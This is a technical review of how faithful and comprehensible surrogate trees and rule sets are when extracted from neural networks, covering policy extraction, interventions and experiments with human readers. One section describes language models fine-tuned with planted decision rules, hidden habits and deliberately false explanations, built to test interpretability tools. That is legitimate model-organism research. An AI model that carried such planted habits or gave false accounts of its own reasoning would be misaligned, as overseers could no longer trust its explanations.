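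The simplified network, which used one-hot attention, closely matched the original on new patterns but not on sequences nested more than ten deep. The original was right about 75% of the time on these deeper sequences, and the simplified network did slightly better. The original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most weight but still answered wrongly because of the weight it gave to other brackets, which one-hot attention removes. Someone who studied the simplified network would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper sequences.

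Calling the test set of familiar patterns "in distribution" could mislead, because it is not a typical sample of the training distribution. It contains only sequences of at most 30 symbols whose order of opening and closing brackets also occurs in the training data. There are about 35 million ways to arrange 16 pairs of brackets, so nearly every new sequence of moderate length has a new pattern. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sequences from the training distribution, the results were almost identical to those for long sequences with new patterns. An ordinary held-out sample would therefore have exposed the failure of the four-dimensional projection, but not that of one-hot attention, which appeared only with nesting deeper than any in the training data.

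In a second experiment, larger transformers were trained on Java code to predict the next character. Simplifying their attention by projection changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. Deeper nesting in Java code made no clear difference. The gap between Java and the other languages was widest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in another language. The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which the network can often predict from the preceding few characters. Agreement on new kinds of input thus depends on what the network has to compute as well as on how unfamiliar the input looks.

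### When the surrogate's output determines the next input

A network that plays a game or steers a robot is called a policy. It receives the current state and outputs an action, which affects the next state. A tree that takes over from the network can soon reach states that the network never would, as in Bewley's driving experiment, so its fidelity has to be measured in those states as well.

Suppose the tree disagrees with the network on a share ε of the states the network visits. Over T steps, the probability of at least one disagreement is at most Tε. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this to prove that the expected outcomes of the two policies differ by at most Tε times the range of possible outcomes. At 98% fidelity, ε is 2%, so after 50 steps the bound equals the full range and no longer guarantees anything.

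The loss can grow with the square of the run's length. If each step earns one point and any disagreement loses all later points, the expected loss is about εT²/2. At 99.9% fidelity, this is about 20 points over 200 steps and 80 points over 400.

Most disagreements do less harm, and some do none. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove that the policy with higher fidelity can perform far worse. In a version of their example, a corridor has 99 cells on each side of the start. A door in the second-to-last cell on the left leads to 300 points. The right end gives slightly less than 300 points, and the left end gives none. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with it on 99 of 100 moves but scores nothing, while one that always goes right agrees on one move in 100 and scores more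 than 299 points.

Their program, VIPER, therefore takes into account how much each decision matters.

1. The network plays, and the program records each state and the network's action.
2. The program trains a tree on these records.
3. The tree plays, and the network labels the states that the tree reaches. The program adds them to the records.
4. The program trains a new tree, giving more weight to states where the worst action would cost much more than the best one, according to the network's own estimates.
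5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 and keeps the tree that performs best.

Without the weighting, this is essentially DAgger, an older method. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to extract trees for the same reason: errors accumulate when a tree learns only from the states the network visits.

On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score one point lower, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. The smaller trees save nodes by giving up agreement with the network in states where disagreement has little effect on the score. That suits someone who wants a readable tree that plays well, but the tree may be wrong about what the network does in those states.

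A perfect score in test games does not rule out serious disagreement either. On a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree and the network it was extracted from both played perfectly. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, though Bastani and colleagues note that it may fail from others. They added one test at the top of the tree, leaving the network unchanged, and then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

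More recent experiments confirm that a surrogate's fidelity can be a poor guide to its performance. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple surrogate for a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9% but played poorly. A tree for the game Road Runner had a fidelity of only 54.7% but outscored its network. The two figures are not directly comparable because the games and networks differ, but in many games several actions work equally well, so choosing a different one from the network does no harm. If performance is all that matters, there may be no need to imitate a network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) describes a method that optimises small trees directly for reward and clearly outperforms VIPER, though the resulting trees do not explain any network.

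Agreement sometimes carries over to inputs unlike the training data. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted trees from networks that steer groups of five to seven simulated drones. The trees matched the networks on 97.9% of held-out states, which still allows about four disagreements per drone in a run of 200 steps. Using a model built from the trees, they calculated a collision probability of 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. They then simulated the original networks, and the safety figures differed from the calculated ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. Even a 0.6-point increase, twice the calculated collision probability, would keep the networks under the limit. The trees had about 1,800 leaves each, which made them more useful for automated verification than for human readers.

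In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often an imitator disagreed with the player it copied, using states the imitator reached in its own games. The imitator was a small neural network, not a tree, and it copied a scripted player of the shooting game Doom. In one live test, it disagreed with the script on 22.7% of these states. Retraining it on states from its own games, labelled with the script's actions, reduced this to 14.9%, and its shots hit more often in new games. Adding the same number of states from the script's games instead did not bring the same improvement.

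## Experiments with planted rules and changes inside the network

All the tests described so far compare outputs. The tree that tests for missed payments would pass them all, even though the lender's network uses only debt, as long as missed payments and debt go together in the data. Planted rules and changes inside the network can reveal more.

### Hidden decision trees in 720 language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, each on its own randomly generated decision tree. In one of three tasks, the network reads a description of a car and answers whether to buy it. Each description has ten fields, five with two possible values (such as a cloth or leather interior) and five numeric (such as price). A tree of depth d, from 1 to 4, tests the same d fields on every path.

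Extraction then takes four steps:

1. The network labels ten random descriptions.
2. A language model, GPT-5.1, receives these examples, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and writes a decision rule in plain words.
3. A second language model, GPT-4.1, applies the written rule to 90 new descriptions.
4. The researchers count how often its answers match the network's.

Zhong and colleagues call the resulting score held-out accuracy. It measures the fidelity of the written rule, because it compares the rule with the network, but it also reflects any mistakes GPT-4.1 makes in applying the rule.

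Their second score, field F1, compares the fields in the written rule with those that affect the network's output. A field counts as affecting the output if replacing its value with a random one changes the output more than 1% of the time. Like the F1 score for outputs, field F1 combines two shares, the share of the rule's fields that affect the output and the share of all fields affecting the output that appear in the rule.

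The most useful tool was RelP (relevance patching). It works backwards from the difference between the network's scores for yes and no to estimate how much each field contributed to that difference. The table covers the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to give an answer without an explanation.

| Depth of planted tree | Fidelity, examples only | Fidelity with RelP | Field F1, examples only | Field F1 with RelP |
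|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |
| Average | 75.0% | 79.7% | 61.6% | 78.4% |

RelP added 4.7 points to average fidelity and 16.8 points to average field F1. At depth 4, its rules contained nearly two of the four relevant fields on average, compared with about one for rules based on the examples alone. This improvement barely shows in fidelity. Copying the label of the most similar of the ten examples, without any rule, gave 59.0% fidelity, between the two fidelity figures for depth 4.

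Zhong and colleagues trained another third of the networks to add a true explanation to each answer, and the last third to add a false one based on irrelevant fields. When GPT-5.1 also received true explanations, average fidelity was 81.8%, higher than with any tool. False explanations lowered average fidelity from 75.0% to 73.1% and field F1 from 64.2% to 56.2%, so the damage was again much easier to see in field F1.

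None of the four other tools that read the network's internal states raised average fidelity by more than half a point. One of them, the logit lens, translates intermediate states into likely next words. On the car task, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in its scores, while whether the network's rule used that field explained only about 2%. For RelP, whether the rule used the field explained 56%. A tool with full access to a network can therefore still mostly reflect what the input is about.

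### Why fidelity and field F1 part

A tree of depth 4 uses only four fields but contains 15 tests, and Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap between the scores to the difficulty of recovering the thresholds. The labels at the leaves are a further obstacle, which a tool that only identifies the right fields cannot remove. If the tree's 16 leaves are equally likely, ten random examples reach between seven and eight of them on average. Even someone who knew every field and threshold would therefore know the answer for only about 48% of new inputs and have to guess the rest, for a fidelity of roughly 74%.

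Conversely, a rule with a wrong field can have high fidelity. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retested 80 of the Pando networks. They ran the RelP extraction five times on one network whose planted tree uses fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The field F1 figures below are calculated from the fields in each written rule.

| Fields in the written rule | Field F1 | Fidelity |
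|---|---|---|
| Interior, price, fuel economy | 67% | 87% |
| Interior, price | 40% | 77% |
| Interior, price | 40% | 76% |
| Fuel economy | 50% | 57% |
| Interior, condition, drivetrain | 33% | 47% |

The planted tree does not use price, but the three rules with the highest fidelity all do. Someone who read the best rule would wrongly conclude that a lower price makes a yes more likely. The rule that uses only fuel economy has a higher field F1 than two of the rules that use price, although its fidelity is about 20 points lower.

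Fidelity ranged from 47% to 87% with the same tool, network and examples, so a figure from a single run is weak evidence about a tool. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated each extraction five times, discarded the highest and lowest results, and averaged the other three.

### What a planted tree leaves out

The depth of a planted tree can overstate its complexity. A tree of depth 2 has four leaves, and because Zhong and colleagues required a near-even split between yes and no, two of them must be yes. Of the six ways to choose those two leaves, two make the second field irrelevant, and another two make the first field irrelevant if both branches test the second at the same threshold. Between a third and two thirds of such trees should therefore depend on only one field.

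Wang and colleagues found that 10 of their 20 trees of depth 2 collapsed, as did 2 of the 20 trees of depth 3. None of the 20 trees of depth 4 collapsed, but the best rule with one field still matched them on 70.5% of inputs on average, compared with 60.8% for RelP's rules. The comparison isn't fair, because Wang and colleagues chose the one-field rule using all 100 labels. Still, it shows that a rule can match a tree on most inputs using a single field, even though its field F1 is at most 40% if all four fields matter.

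Collapsed trees also made networks that had kept more of their general abilities after fine-tuning seem easier to explain. This correlation appeared even when GPT-5.1 worked from the ten examples alone, although a network's abilities cannot affect a rule written from ten correct labels. It arose because simple trees were both easier to recover and less damaging to train into a network, and it disappeared once Wang and colleagues controlled for simplicity.

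A planted tree also does not reveal how the network computes its answers. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their networks encode decision trees internally, and they established which fields matter by changing inputs and observing outputs. Field F1 would detect the error in the tree that tests for missed payments, because changing missed payments alone would not change the output of the lender's network. It would not distinguish between two networks that respond to the same fields in the same way through different internal steps.

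Planting a rule can also change a network in ways that ordinary training would not. The 80 Pando networks scored about 14% below the original Gemma on a conversation test, and an AI judge could tell their written reasoning from the original's about 77% of the time. When Wang and colleagues retrained them on the same rules by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the networks that regained the most general ability.

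In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on 61 small language models with planted habits, such as turning any conversation about food towards Italian dishes. They planted the habits with seven training methods, adjusted so that the habit appeared about equally often. How easily the tools uncovered the habit still varied widely between methods. The habit was often hardest to uncover when it came from a modified version of the model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how an unplanned habit would arise. The result suggests that success on planted rules may overstate success on rules that a network learned by itself, although the habits in this study weren't decision trees.

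### Changing the network's internal values

An interchange intervention can check whether a certain group of hidden units carries the result of one of a tree's tests. Suppose the tree first tests whether debt is above 10. A researcher runs the network on one applicant with a debt of 5 and another with a debt of 20, then runs the first applicant again with the values of those units replaced by their values from the second applicant's run. If the units do carry the result, the network should now give the output that the tree gives when its first test comes out as yes and everything else about the first applicant stays the same.

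Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns such tests into a score:

fidelity under intervention = 1 − E[ d( network's output after the change, surrogate's output after the matching change ) ]

Here d measures the disagreement between the outputs, for example as 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The average is over stated distributions of inputs and of changes. If no changes are made, the score is ordinary fidelity.

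The choice of changes matters as much as the choice of inputs. One of Asiaee's examples swaps each internal variable in the explanation with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5. With ten variables, a probability of 0.1 leaves all of them unchanged in about 35% of tests, and those tests measure only ordinary fidelity. At 0.5, all ten are unchanged in about one test in a thousand.

These test scores are also subject to sampling error. Asiaee's general formula requires about 4,600 tests for a margin of 2 points at 95% confidence, if the researcher fixes the number in advance. If the researcher instead checks the score after every test and stops when it looks good, the simplest valid margin after 4,600 tests is 4.8 points. A more refined method reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

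Most extracted trees do not contain enough information for an interchange test. A pedagogical method such as TREPAN does not specify which hidden units correspond to which condition, so researchers have to supply that correspondence. A failed test may then mean that the correspondence is wrong rather than the tree.

### A four-part test

Biloš and colleagues combine output scores with an intervention in their study of networks that fill in missing labels in tables. They accept a surrogate as faithful if it meets four conditions:

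- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
- Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is at least 0.8.
- It still matches the network after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule mentions.

In Biloš and colleagues' rule for TabPFNv2, each labelled row votes for its own label, with a weight equal to the attention it receives from the new row at layer 9. They report that this rule met the joint criterion on 40 of 49 data sets (82%), and that the class-average rule for TabICLv2 met it on 43 (88%).

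According to the paper's appendix, those counts apply only the first two conditions, so they are less demanding than they sound. Over all 49 data sets, the vote was on average 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2, which exceeds the three-point limit. If it was within three points on 40 of them, it must have fallen short by an average of about 14 points or more on the other nine. The vote did worst on images of handwritten digits with ten classes, where the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.76.

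Badly scaled probabilities can also meet the correlation condition easily, because correlation ignores scale. This is why the class-average rule could pass even though it is a very poor guide to TabICLv2's confidence.

The evidence for the fourth condition does not quite fit its definition. Biloš and colleagues replaced TabPFNv2's attention at layer 9 with equal weights for all rows, and accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always predicting the most common class. This shows that the network needs the component in the rule. Testing the condition as stated would require flattening attention everywhere else and checking whether the vote still matches the network. They acknowledge that their experiment establishes only necessity and that later steps may contribute.

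For TabICLv2, the main evidence comes from swapping rules between networks. The class-average rule reaches 85.4% accuracy on TabICLv2's internal representations but only 52.3% on TabPFNv2's. The vote reaches 47.0% on TabICLv2's and 80.4% on TabPFNv2's. This is useful because output agreement alone hardly distinguished the two networks.

Biloš and colleagues also used the rules to predict which changes to the data would reduce each network's accuracy. If TabPFNv2 acts like a vote among similar rows, flipping the labels of the most central rows should hurt it. This lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in TabICLv2, which supposedly uses class averages. Replacing each value by its rank, an attack aimed at those averages, lowered accuracy by 10.1 points in TabICLv2 and 8.0 in TabPFNv2. Both attacks exposed weaknesses, but neither clearly distinguished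 the two rules.

They write that the rules "are not claims about internal computation" and present them as simple, testable descriptions of each network's input-output behaviour. The experiments don't support much more than that. The interventions show that the vote depends on a component the network needs, but they don't show what else the network does with that component.

### Rules for a single internal feature

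A surrogate can describe one internal part of a network instead of its final output. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They first used sparse autoencoders to express each attention head's output as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then derived rules for individual features from the network's weights. A typical rule is "if the text contains 'If' and later 'then', the feature is active".

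To score the rules for a feature, they took the 100 texts that activated it most and 100 random texts on which it was inactive. They set half aside for evaluation and measured precision, recall and F1 for predicting whether the feature was active. About 100 rules per feature were enough to describe most features well. At that rate, describing the 100 features they sampled from each of the model's 144 heads would take about 1.4 million rules.

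This scoring overstates the rules' quality because it leaves out texts that activate a feature only weakly and makes the feature active in half of all cases. Suppose a rule matches 90% of the texts on which a feature is active and 10% of the others. Its precision is 90% on the balanced test, but only about 8% on ordinary text if the feature is active 1% of the time.

The rules worked less well in later layers, whose inputs have already been heavily processed. They also missed two kinds of behaviour. Some features depend on how often a word occurs, such as one that responds more strongly when "games" appears repeatedly. Others depend on a word being absent, such as one that normally activates at the end of a web address but is suppressed if "twitter" appears in the text.

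Such suppressing words appeared in only 5% to 25% of the texts that matched a rule, so an average over ordinary texts gives them little weight. Friedman and colleagues tested them by adding a suppressing word to the start of texts that activated a feature in the first layer. Activation fell, and fell further as they added more copies. The experiment changes the input and not the network's internal values, but it checks a specific prediction that a random sample might barely test.

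### Agreement on answers and on what drives them

Changing inputs can also show whether two models respond to the same evidence. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) studied this for closed language models, whose internals are not public. Researchers may want to examine an open language model in place of a closed one, so the surrogate is the open model rather than a rule set.

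They gave eleven models yes/no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then removed one sentence at a time and took the shift in this preference as that sentence's attribution. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's scores explains.

| What they compared | Median r² |
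|---|---|
| Preferences between the two answers | 0.718 |
| Attributions of sentences | 0.451 |
| Attributions of single words | 0.168 |

Two models can therefore agree on the answers and still disagree about which parts of the passage matter. However, the gap is partly due to the scoring, because both models tend to favour yes when the correct answer is yes, and this alone raises r² for preferences. Among questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, the order reversed, with r² about 0.2 for preferences and above 0.5 for attributions. Preferences vary less among these questions, which can lower r², so the reversal does not mean that the models agree more on reasons than on answers.

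Comparing models' internals could not replace this test. The open models had similar attention patterns, with a median r² of 0.904 between models, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Studying where an open model attends would therefore be almost no help in finding which sentences drive a closed model's answers.

Researchers can run the same kind of check on a tree or rule set. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, calls it "internal faithfulness" and suggests comparing the features that matter most to the surrogate and to the network, or the changes that flip each one's output. For the lender, raising an applicant's debt without changing the payment record would be enough to show the difference, because the network would change its answer and the tree would not. Despite the metric's name, this check requires only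 queries, but the inputs it needs may be rare or absent in the data.

Planted rules show whether an extraction method can find the right features in networks built for the purpose, and changed inputs test whether a particular surrogate has found them in a network that people use. Both tests still depend on the relation between inputs and outputs. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) illustrates this general limitation with two models that compute the same function through different internal structures, so every score based on outputs is the same for both. Telling the models apart requires a change inside the network, and first specifying which units should correspond to which part of the surrogate.

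## Rule counts, tree depth and experiments with human readers

Extracted rules are of little use to someone who cannot follow them, even if they match the network almost everywhere and test the same features. Researchers usually use the number of rules or leaves as a proxy for comprehensibility. These counts are exact and easy to compute, but they can rank the same two surrogates in opposite orders.

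### Counts that disagree

The usual size measures are the numbers of rules, conditions, leaves and distinct features, and a tree's depth, which is the number of tests on its longest path. Schaaf and colleagues used the average number of tests before an input reaches a leaf. Unlike the other measures, this one depends on the inputs as well as the tree. If a leaf at depth d receives a share w of the inputs, then

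average path = sum of w × d over all leaves

Two trees with eight leaves each can differ in how many conditions a reader checks. If the tree is balanced, every path has three tests. If it is a chain, each test sends some inputs to a leaf and the rest to the next test, as in an ordered rule list. When half of the remaining inputs leave the chain at each step, all inputs take the first test, half take the second, a quarter take the third, and so on. A reader of the chain then checks 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/64 conditions on average, or about 2, compared with 3 for the balanced tree.

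| Measure | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 8 | 8 |
| Tests | 7 | 7 |
| Depth | 3 | 7 |
| Conditions, with each path written out as a rule | 24 | 35 |
| Average path, if all leaves are equally common | 3 | 4.4 |
| Average path, if half of the remaining inputs leave the chain at each step | 3 | 2.0 |

The balanced tree is shallower and has fewer total conditions, but the chain has the shorter average path as long as most inputs leave early. If a lender's applicants change so that most reach the end of the chain, its average path approaches seven, even though the tree is the same. The total of 24 or 35 conditions matters to someone who has to approve the whole surrogate before it is used, while the average path matters more to someone who looks up one applicant at a time.

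Counts also depend on notation. Craven's three rules contain nine conditions, while the equivalent M-of-N form is one rule with four. This shorter form can obscure how many ordinary rules it replaces. A rule that requires at least five of ten conditions, for example, replaces 252. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) allows several values in one condition, so a single rule can describe people who are married or divorced and live in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon. With one value per condition, describing the same group takes eight rules.

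Repeated features can make a surrogate look larger than it is. If all seven tests in the chain compare debt with rising thresholds, each leaf is a range of debt, and the 35 conditions reduce to 14. A reader also has only one feature to think about. A chain that tested seven different features would have the same depth and the same number of leaves and tests.

### How people use small trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested which of these counts matter to readers. They wrote 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as bird and reptile. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. The 69 respondents were all researchers, university staff or students in computing. Of these, 52 answered every question and the others answered only the first group.

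| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal from a table of its features | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find which features would have to change to put an animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find the feature that makes some members of a class unusual | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Readers made the fewest mistakes when classifying an animal, which is a simulation task. People who consult a surrogate often have questions more like the last two tasks. A rejected applicant wants to know what would have to change, and an auditor looks for odd exceptions. Data-mining experts answered 96% and 89% of the questions on these two tasks correctly, compared with 83% and 64% for students. The same tree can therefore be much less comprehensible to one group than to another, a difference that leaf counts don't measure.

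Respondents may also have answered some questions correctly without using the tree. Piltaver and colleagues chose animals so that every respondent would know the subject, but a respondent who sees "feathers: yes" in the table can answer "bird" from general knowledge.

Response time depended most on what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer the question. In the classification task, they compared questions that differed in depth by one step, keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches per test the same. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16, but correctness did not change. Extra leaves also slowed readers down, but mainly on questions that were already hard, because a reader who needs a leaf near the top can ignore the rest of the tree.

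The time respondents needed depended on how far down a tree they had to go, but they evidently judged a tree's difficulty by its size. When they rated 11 whole trees for difficulty, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with depth. The effect of depth on the ratings remains uncertain because, with so few trees, the usual 95% interval around 0.57 runs from about −0.05 to 0.87.

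An extraction program that minimises leaves should therefore produce trees that people find easy on first sight. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important information and the most common cases near the top, so that the trees are quick to use. One of their proposed measures is a weighted sum of the leaf depths, where lower is better. The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. With equal weights, the balanced tree above scores 24 and the chain 35. If each leaf is weighted by its share of the inputs, the sum is the average path length, which is 3 for the balanced tree and 2 for the chain.

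Presentation mattered about as much as size. In side-by-side comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3, respondents favoured a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.92 points on average. They favoured a drawn tree over the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points, and meaningful names over meaningless ones by 1.54. Ratings for two nine-leaf trees with depths of 2 and 4 differed by only 0.15. When comparing a tree with three-way splits to its deeper version with two-way splits, a majority had a clear preference but were evenly divided over which was better, so no single size measure will suit both groups.

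### The cost of an extra line or concept

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed participants an alien's circumstances, a set of rules about its food preferences and a recommended meal, and asked them to check whether the meal agreed with the rules. They used fictional aliens so that participants couldn't answer from general knowledge. A parallel version used medicines instead of meals. The analysis included 452 of the 600 people recruited online, and nearly all of the others had failed the practice questions.

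In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), largely the same team recruited another 900 people and kept 367. This time participants had to verify a recommendation, make one themselves from the rules (simulation), and say whether changing one circumstance would change whether the recommendation was right (a counterfactual question).

The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one property at a time. One property was the number of new concepts. For example, a line might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and a later line would then use "windy" as a condition. Without the new concept, the researchers wrote out "coughing or checking the news" wherever it was needed. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly, with the range across the food and medicine versions.

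| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues (verification only) | Lage and colleagues (three tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines instead of writing them out in place | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |
| One more appearance of each input condition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

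New concepts slowed readers in both experiments. Repeated conditions had a small effect, which could have been chance in the second experiment. Both teams had expected separate definitions to help by breaking a long line into simpler ones, but readers were considerably slower with them. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan.

This matters for decompositional extraction, where hidden units can serve as conditions in further rules. Each hidden unit left in the final rule set is a new concept for the reader, usually without a meaningful name. Replacing the units with their definitions removes these concepts but makes the lines longer. The experiments suggest that this is worth doing for a handful of short definitions, but they included no definitions like those a wide network would need.

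Each extra line added about three times as much time in the first experiment as in the second, although both used the same aliens and much the same rules. Going from 2 lines to 10 added 26 to 30 seconds in the first and 8 to 9 in the second. Part of the reason may be that the second figure is an average over three tasks. Either way, there is no fixed rate for converting a rule count into reading time.

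Changes to the rules had little effect on correctness. Lage and colleagues found no significant effects. Narayanan and colleagues found two, both in the medicine version. More lines lowered participants' correctness, and more new concepts raised it, even though they also slowed participants down. Perhaps the extra concepts made people concentrate. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly made them slower. A loan officer with thirty seconds per case might make more mistakes instead.

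The choice of task had a clearer effect on correctness than the rules did. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a fifth to a quarter of those for simulation. Someone who got 95% of simulations right would then get about 80% of counterfactual questions right. Guessing would give 50%, since these were yes-or-no questions. These figures describe only people who passed the practice questions, who were 41% of those recruited in the second experiment.

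Participants were less satisfied when responses took longer. They rated longer rules and rules with more concepts as harder to use. In the experiment on length, they rated counterfactual questions about one point harder than simulation questions on a five-point scale. Lage and colleagues caution that participants may have preferred quicker tasks because finishing sooner raised their hourly pay.

### Sets, lists, tables and layout

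Format can affect comprehension even when the logic stays the same. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, found that people described the boundaries between classes faster and more accurately from independent rules than from an ordered list. Part of the reason is that a reader describing when the fifth rule of a list applies has to add that the first four do not. Piltaver and colleagues found that putting "not" into a statement slowed readers and caused more errors than any change they made to a tree's structure.

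Wang had 66 students use five rule models of credit card default to predict two cases each. The students made the most mistakes with the ordered list, even though a list should make it easier to classify a single case, because the reader can stop at the first rule that applies. Wang suspects that the list's chain of "else if" clauses caused the mistakes.

Size does not explain that result. The list had 15 conditions on average, while two of the other models had 23 and 35. Response time roughly followed size, and students took less than half as long with the 10-condition model as with either of the two largest. A designer who chose by speed would have ranked the list above two models that students used more accurately. The evidence on accuracy is limited because students gave only 132 answers for each format. If 80% were correct, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either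 way, and wider if answers from the same student are correlated.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees and rules with decision tables, which list combinations of feature values next to their outputs. Business students who had never used any of the formats classified loan applicants, checked statements against the models, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The students were more accurate with tables and preferred them. Every case matched exactly one entry in these tables, so readers never had to resolve a conflict between entries.

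Tables do not always work best. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes an older experiment on investment strategies in which trees worked better than tables. In another experiment it describes, structured if-then-else text worked better than either when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. This task is close to the reverse of classifying a case, so the results need not conflict.

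The same three researchers tested the layout of rules separately from their logic in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021). They showed 18 rules about disease risk to four groups totalling 338 people. One group read the rules as ordinary text. The other three saw them with each feature in its own column, shown as words, coloured shapes or both.

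Readers of the plain text took just over 40 seconds to answer questions such as which outcome is most common among the rules that match a high calcium level. Columns cut this time by 18 to 19 seconds, whichever symbols they contained. When the question started from the outcome, such as which magnesium level is most common among the rules that predict high risk, columns saved 7 to 11 seconds, and coloured shapes saved the most. Accuracy differed by at most three percentage points. Confidence was up to a quarter of a point higher with columns on a five-point scale, although the researchers had expected people to be more confident with the familiar text.

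Every size measure was identical for all four groups, yet one layout nearly halved the reading time for some questions. Decision tables also put features in fixed positions, which may partly explain why they did well with the business students. Layout can therefore determine the result of a comparison between two extraction methods if one team prints its rules in columns and the other prints them as sentences.

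### Longer rules can seem more plausible

A rule can be easy to follow and still seem wrong to its readers. People may sometimes find a longer rule more plausible than a shorter one. For example, they might find "if debt > 10 and income < 20 and the applicant has missed two payments, refuse" more plausible than "if debt > 10, refuse", even though every applicant who meets the longer rule also meets the shorter one.

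One mistaken reason to find the longer rule more convincing is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Refused applicants who meet all three conditions cannot outnumber refused applicants with a debt above 10.

But a reader may prefer the longer rule because it is more precise, and would be right to. Precision can rise with each added condition, as it did in the search for an anchor on Craven's network. A reader may also prefer the longer rule because the extra conditions fit their picture of a bad borrower or mention features they recognise, even if the rule is no more precise. A plausibility rating does not distinguish between these reasons.

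Experiments on size and understanding also give mixed results. Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. Piltaver and colleagues cite one of these, in which 50 students compared pairs of trees and rule sets, as evidence that more complex models are harder to understand. Both readings can be correct if more complex models are usually, but not always, harder to understand. For example, a tree cut down to two tests may seem wrong to readers because it leaves out something they all know to be important.

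Plausibility is the wrong criterion for someone who wants to know what a network does. If the network refuses loans for a strange reason, a faithful rule will seem strange too, and an extraction method that favours rules people find sensible may discard it.

### Following the surrogate or predicting the network

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reported an experiment with 50 people and a tree extracted from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The tree tests 16 numbers that the network computes from the screen, and it does not mention ghosts or pellets. One path leads to move 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. Readers can follow this path by comparing numbers, but they cannot learn from it why the network makes that move.

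Participants saw the tree and the features of a game state, and had to work out the move. They answered four such questions and then rated their trust in the tree. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's move, even if the network would have chosen a different one. The paper presents the answers and response times only as charts, and the study had no comparison group that saw a different model or no model at all.

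The printed tree is cut to a depth of three, but the reported fidelity is for the full tree, so the printed tree's fidelity is unknown. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts with a test of feature 13. Readers can get past that test only if they assume that missing features are zero. Four questions about one tree are not enough to support Qian and colleagues' conclusion that their method preserves human comprehension.

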